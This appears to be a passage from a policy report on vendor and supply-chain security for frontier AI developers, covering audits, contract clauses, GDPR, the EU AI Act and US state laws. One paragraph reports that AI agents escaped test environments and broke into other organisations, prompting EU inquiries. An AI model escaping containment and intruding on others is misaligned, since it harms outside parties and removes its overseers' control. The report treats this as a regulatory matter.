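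An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular product can use it against every customer, while a flaw in an internal tool works against only one target. Attackers therefore have less reason to look for flaws in internal tools, although cheap AI agents weaken this protection. Cathedral's test is one piece of evidence for building in-house, since its agents failed against Anthropic's own software and succeeded against commercial products. A careful developer would still write its own software only for small, simple tools or for systems so central that it can keep a permanent team on them, and no developer should write its own login cryptography.

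**People work more slowly.** Staff use outside tools to save time, and some of the most productive tools need wide access. Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI teammate inside Slack, in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor*). An Anthropic employee told Willison that an internal version makes 65% of the code changes that Anthropic's product engineers merge. Banning such connections would slow work a great deal, and overly strict rules drive people to sign up for tools privately, without the developer's knowledge.

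The expected-loss figures help a developer decide which costs are worth paying. In the invented example, a support or analytics vendor accounts for $40,000 of expected loss a year. If removing it cost 50 employees an hour a week, at $100 an hour for 50 working weeks, the lost time would cost $250,000 a year, so the developer should keep the vendor. If an engineer could cut the expected loss by three quarters by spending $10,000 worth of time restricting the vendor, the developer would save $30,000 a year. Most of the gains from minimisation probably come from routine restrictions like this.

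Replacing a vendor sometimes improves productivity. OpenAI and Anthropic replaced their code storage because the old systems slowed them down, and Newman reports that Anthropic's automated tests and research jobs now fetch code in seconds instead of minutes. A smaller developer that merges a few hundred changes a day doesn't have this incentive to switch.

The table applies these arguments to the main types of vendor.

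| Type of vendor | Which argument fits better | Reasonable step |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracking | For minimisation, since the records are valuable and only staff need them | Self-host inside the research network |
| Code hosting | For minimisation at the largest developers, against it at small ones | Bring the main repository in-house, or restrict tokens and staff accounts |
| Product analytics | For minimisation, since most fields are unnecessary | Send a few fields through the developer's own server |
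| Customer support | Mixed, since agents need the data but not for long | Keep, with redaction and early deletion |
| Email, payroll and HR | Against, since replacing them is costly and brings new flaws | Keep, with few connections to other software |
| Login | Against, since specialists do it better | Keep, with hardware keys and emergency accounts |
| Cloud infrastructure | Against, since few developers can build enough of their own | Keep, and put weights with as few hosts as possible |
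| Small tools that few people use | For minimisation, since little depends on them | Remove, and revoke their tokens |

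## Audits, contracts and legal duties

A developer can limit what a vendor receives, but it has little say over how the vendor runs its own systems. Before signing, it can ask for evidence from audits, questionnaires and security ratings. After a breach, the developer relies on the contract and the law.

### What an auditor examines

Customers of SaaS companies most often ask for a SOC 2 report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes it as an independent accounting firm's opinion on the vendor's controls, which are the rules and routines that protect its systems. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add any of availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A vendor that stores chat transcripts can therefore provide a genuine report that doesn't cover confidentiality.

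A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of at least three months, and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. Suppose a vendor's rule is to close a departing employee's accounts within a day. A Type II auditor might pick 25 people who left during the period and compare their leaving dates with the login system's records. The auditor is checking whether the vendor followed its rule, not looking for an intruder. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report lists them as exceptions, and the customer has to judge how much they matter.

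The evidence in an audit report also ages. If the audit period ends in December 2026 and the report comes out in February 2027, customers will rely on it until the next one comes out a year later. By then, the newest evidence in the first report will be more than 13 months old.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security, including how it identifies risks, assigns responsibility for them and checks its own work. An accredited body audits this management system and issues a public certificate valid for three years, according to Hacken's *SOC 2 vs ISO 27001*. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that the first stage of the audit takes two to three days and the second takes one to two weeks for most organisations. Auditors normally return each year for a shorter check.

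Questionnaires are cheaper than audits but provide weaker evidence, because the vendor answers for itself. Anthropic advises companies to ask suppliers whether they scan their own code and how they are preparing for attackers who exploit flaws faster. Even honest answers can mislead. In 2023, an Okta salesperson could truthfully have written that employees used two-factor login, even though the service account the attacker used to get in had none.

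Security ratings firms scan the systems a vendor exposes to the internet for unpatched servers, expired certificates and similar faults, and turn the results into a score. They can repeat the scan every day without the vendor's cooperation, but they can't see who holds an administrator's password or how long the vendor keeps old tokens.

### What goes unseen

HITRUST lists several ways a professionally prepared report can still be insufficient. The audit may cover a different service from the one the customer uses, important controls may be optional or vaguely described, and the vendor's own suppliers may fall outside the scope. HITRUST sells a competing certificate, but the incidents of 2025 and 2026 support its criticisms. The second Fireworks intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted development machines, and an audit of the customer-facing service could have left out both the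 provider and the machines.

An audit of the vendor also does not cover the permissions that customers grant to its product. Drift's tokens could read support cases because administrators at hundreds of companies had allowed it. Those permissions were in the customers' Salesforce accounts, which Salesloft's auditor would not have examined.

### Whether the checks predict breaches

There is little direct evidence on whether audit reports identify secure vendors. Survey data from Israeli firms suggest that security controls themselves work. Firms often buy protection after a break-in, so a simple comparison would make well-protected firms look more prone to breaches. The researchers used the firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive to correct for this, and found that adopting more controls lowered the chance of a breach. That is a reason to want vendors with good controls, but it does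 not establish that an audit report identifies them.

*The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* describes an online experiment with 202 people in which a certificate from an independent body softened investors' reactions to a data breach. A vendor therefore has a commercial reason to get a certificate whether or not it prevents breaches.

Because breaches are rare, even a good predictor would flag many vendors that won't be breached. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rating flags 80% of the vendors that will suffer a breach in the next year and 10% of those that won't. If 100 vendors each have a 2% chance of a breach that year, two will be breached on average. The rating would flag 1.6 of those and 9.8 of the other 98, so only about 14% of flagged vendors would have a breach. That is seven times the average rate, which is a good reason to restrict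 flagged vendors first but not to drop them all. One breach in five would still come from an unflagged vendor.

### Contract terms after a compromise

A contractual deadline could have let OpenAI warn its users about the Mixpanel breach sooner. Mixpanel discovered its attacker on November 9, 2025, but OpenAI did not receive the stolen dataset until November 25. It published its warning the next day. If the contract had required Mixpanel to report a suspected breach within 24 hours and hand over the affected data within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had the dataset by November 12 and, working at the same speed, would have warned its users on November 13. The thief would have had about four days, instead of 17, to send phishing messages to people who did not know that their details had leaked.

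The deadline would not have sped up Mixpanel's investigation, much of which may have been spent working out what the attacker had taken. A useful clause would therefore require the vendor to hand over raw logs instead of finished findings. OpenAI could presumably have exported its own Mixpanel data at any time, but only Mixpanel's logs could show which part the attacker had copied. With those logs, OpenAI could have identified the stolen data itself.

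If the deadline for notifying customers starts when the vendor confirms a breach, the vendor can investigate for weeks without breaking the contract. Starting it at the first reasonable suspicion is better for customers, though it produces some false alarms. Neither rule helps if the vendor doesn't believe there is a problem, as when Okta discounted 1Password's early report. 1Password might have found the intruder sooner if it had been entitled to see, on request, every access to its own support files.

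A contract should also set how long the vendor keeps records of token use, because logs are useful only if the vendor still has them. These records take up little space, and Gainsight's retention period of one year was too short.

A deletion clause should set a date, list the data it covers, including backups, and require written confirmation. After a break-in, though, immediate deletion can destroy evidence, such as whose names were in the customer's files. The vendor should give the customer a copy of the files and preserve the logs before it deletes anything.

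The same terms have to apply to the vendor's own suppliers, and the notification deadlines add up. If a cloud provider has 72 hours to tell an inference provider, which has 72 hours to tell a software company, which has 72 hours to tell its customers, the customers may not hear for nine days. With 24 hours at each stage, they would hear within three days.

A contract should let a customer disconnect a vendor as quickly as Uber and Notion disconnected Fireworks, on suspicion alone and without paying a penalty. It should also require the vendor to keep helping afterwards. Without these terms, the customer may delay disconnecting while its lawyers review the termination clause.

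Compensation is worth less than these rights because vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees. If a support vendor charges $100,000 a year and a compromise does $2 million of harm, the cap covers 5%. A frontier developer can probably negotiate better terms with a start-up that wants its business, but it has less leverage over a large cloud company. An employee who signs up for a free tool gets whatever terms are on the website.

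### Personal data: the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data, but among the laws discussed here it deals most directly with vendors. A company that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data for a controller is a processor. When someone visits OpenAI's website, OpenAI would normally be the controller and an analytics vendor the processor. When a business sends prompts through OpenAI's API, the business is normally the controller of any personal data in those prompts, OpenAI the processor, and OpenAI's vendors the subprocessors.

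Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract with each processor. The processor must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It can't bring in a subprocessor without the controller's authorisation. If that authorisation is general, the processor must announce new subprocessors so that the controller can object, which is largely why developers publish lists of them. The processor must impose the same duties on the subprocessor and remains liable if the subprocessor fails to meet them.

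Under the GDPR, a controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no number of hours, so the parties have to set any fixed deadline in the contract.

The European Commission has proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, and requiring reports only for higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according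 to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and that any line can still change until the two sides agree. If the higher threshold becomes law, regulators might never hear about some leaks of names and email addresses like Mixpanel's.

### Model security: the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires companies to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their most capable models and those models' physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under *Recital 115*, published on the European Commission's website, the duty applies "along the entire model lifecycle" and the things to secure include weights, algorithms, servers and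 data sets. A developer that stores weights with a cloud company would presumably be responsible for securing that copy too. A support desk or analytics vendor falls outside the duty unless it could be used to reach the model.

The details are in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI, now SpaceXSI, as a signatory to the safety and security chapter. It does not list Meta.

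Zacherl (2025) reproduces the full text of the *Code of Practice*, which requires signatories to set a goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no initial access to the target. Someone who buys a working vendor token already has some access, so a developer that wants to cover such buyers has to add them to its goal.

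Several of the code's security measures affect vendors, although none is about suppliers as such:

- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights.
- It runs background checks on contractors who could gain access to those weights.
- It restricts the sharing of accounts, which would have mattered to the group that used Mythos Preview through vendors' shared logins.
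- Outside testers must have suitable security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.

The code also bars a developer from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside testers' tests without permission. That rule would still apply if the developer moved the testers onto its own machines for security. None of the security commitment applies to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

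A developer has five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. These deadlines would apply if weights were stolen from a hosting partner, but not to the Mixpanel breach, which involved no model.

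Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by demanding information and access to models, requiring fixes, restricting or recalling models, and imposing fines. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's first choice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

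The first formal cases may indirectly concern a vendor. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped test environments and broke into other organisations. Investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by its vendor Irregular, so a case could show how far the Commission holds a developer responsible for a testing partner's mistake. However, the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers these tests.

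### California and New York

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". The law sets no rules for developers' vendors.

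Under the reporting rule, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or injury. Under that definition, a foreign government could copy a model from a cloud provider and run it quietly for years without triggering a report. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

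New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act follows much of the wording of California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, now identifies large developers by their revenue. The main difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which Pozza and colleagues give as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer waiting for a vendor's logs may take some time to determine this.

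A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, they include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so a customer can't sue under it.

| Law | Vendors | Weights | Personal data | What the company must report |
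|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any that handle personal data | Not as such | Yes | Breaches that put people at risk, to the regulator within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code | Only contractors, testers and hosts close to the model | Yes | Not its subject | Serious breaches involving the model, including weight theft, within five days under the code |
| California SB 53 | No | Unreleased weights | No | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; weight theft only if it causes death or injury |
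| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | Largely as in California | No | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

All four laws protect internal research the least. If a thief copied a developer's Slack messages about training methods from a vendor, and the messages contained no personal data that put anyone at risk, the developer would probably not have to report the theft under any of them. Uber and Mercor filed notices under US state breach laws, but those laws, too, protect individuals' details.

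### What the developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share one set of public commitments, the code's measures on weights, contractors and testers. Their own statements differ more.

After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI promised to raise its requirements for vendors but did not say what they were. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lists vetting outside suppliers and software libraries among the security controls for its more capable models.

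Anthropic's most specific rules are those it set for testing partners in August 2026, such as sealed environments and live monitoring. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy also required Anthropic to document how a model running in a partner's environment would meet the company's security standard. In April 2026, Anthropic advised other companies on questioning suppliers, but it did not state in that advice what it demands of its own vendors.

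Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND's security levels according to a model's capabilities. It focuses on protecting weights, so it is relevant to hosting partners but much less so to a sales tool or a labelling firm.

Neither OpenAI's Mixpanel post nor Anthropic's advice gives a notice deadline for vendors, a minimum period for keeping logs or a date for deleting data. In California, SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about doing so. The state can therefore enforce a vendor rule written into a framework, but that provision does not cover promises made only in a blog post.
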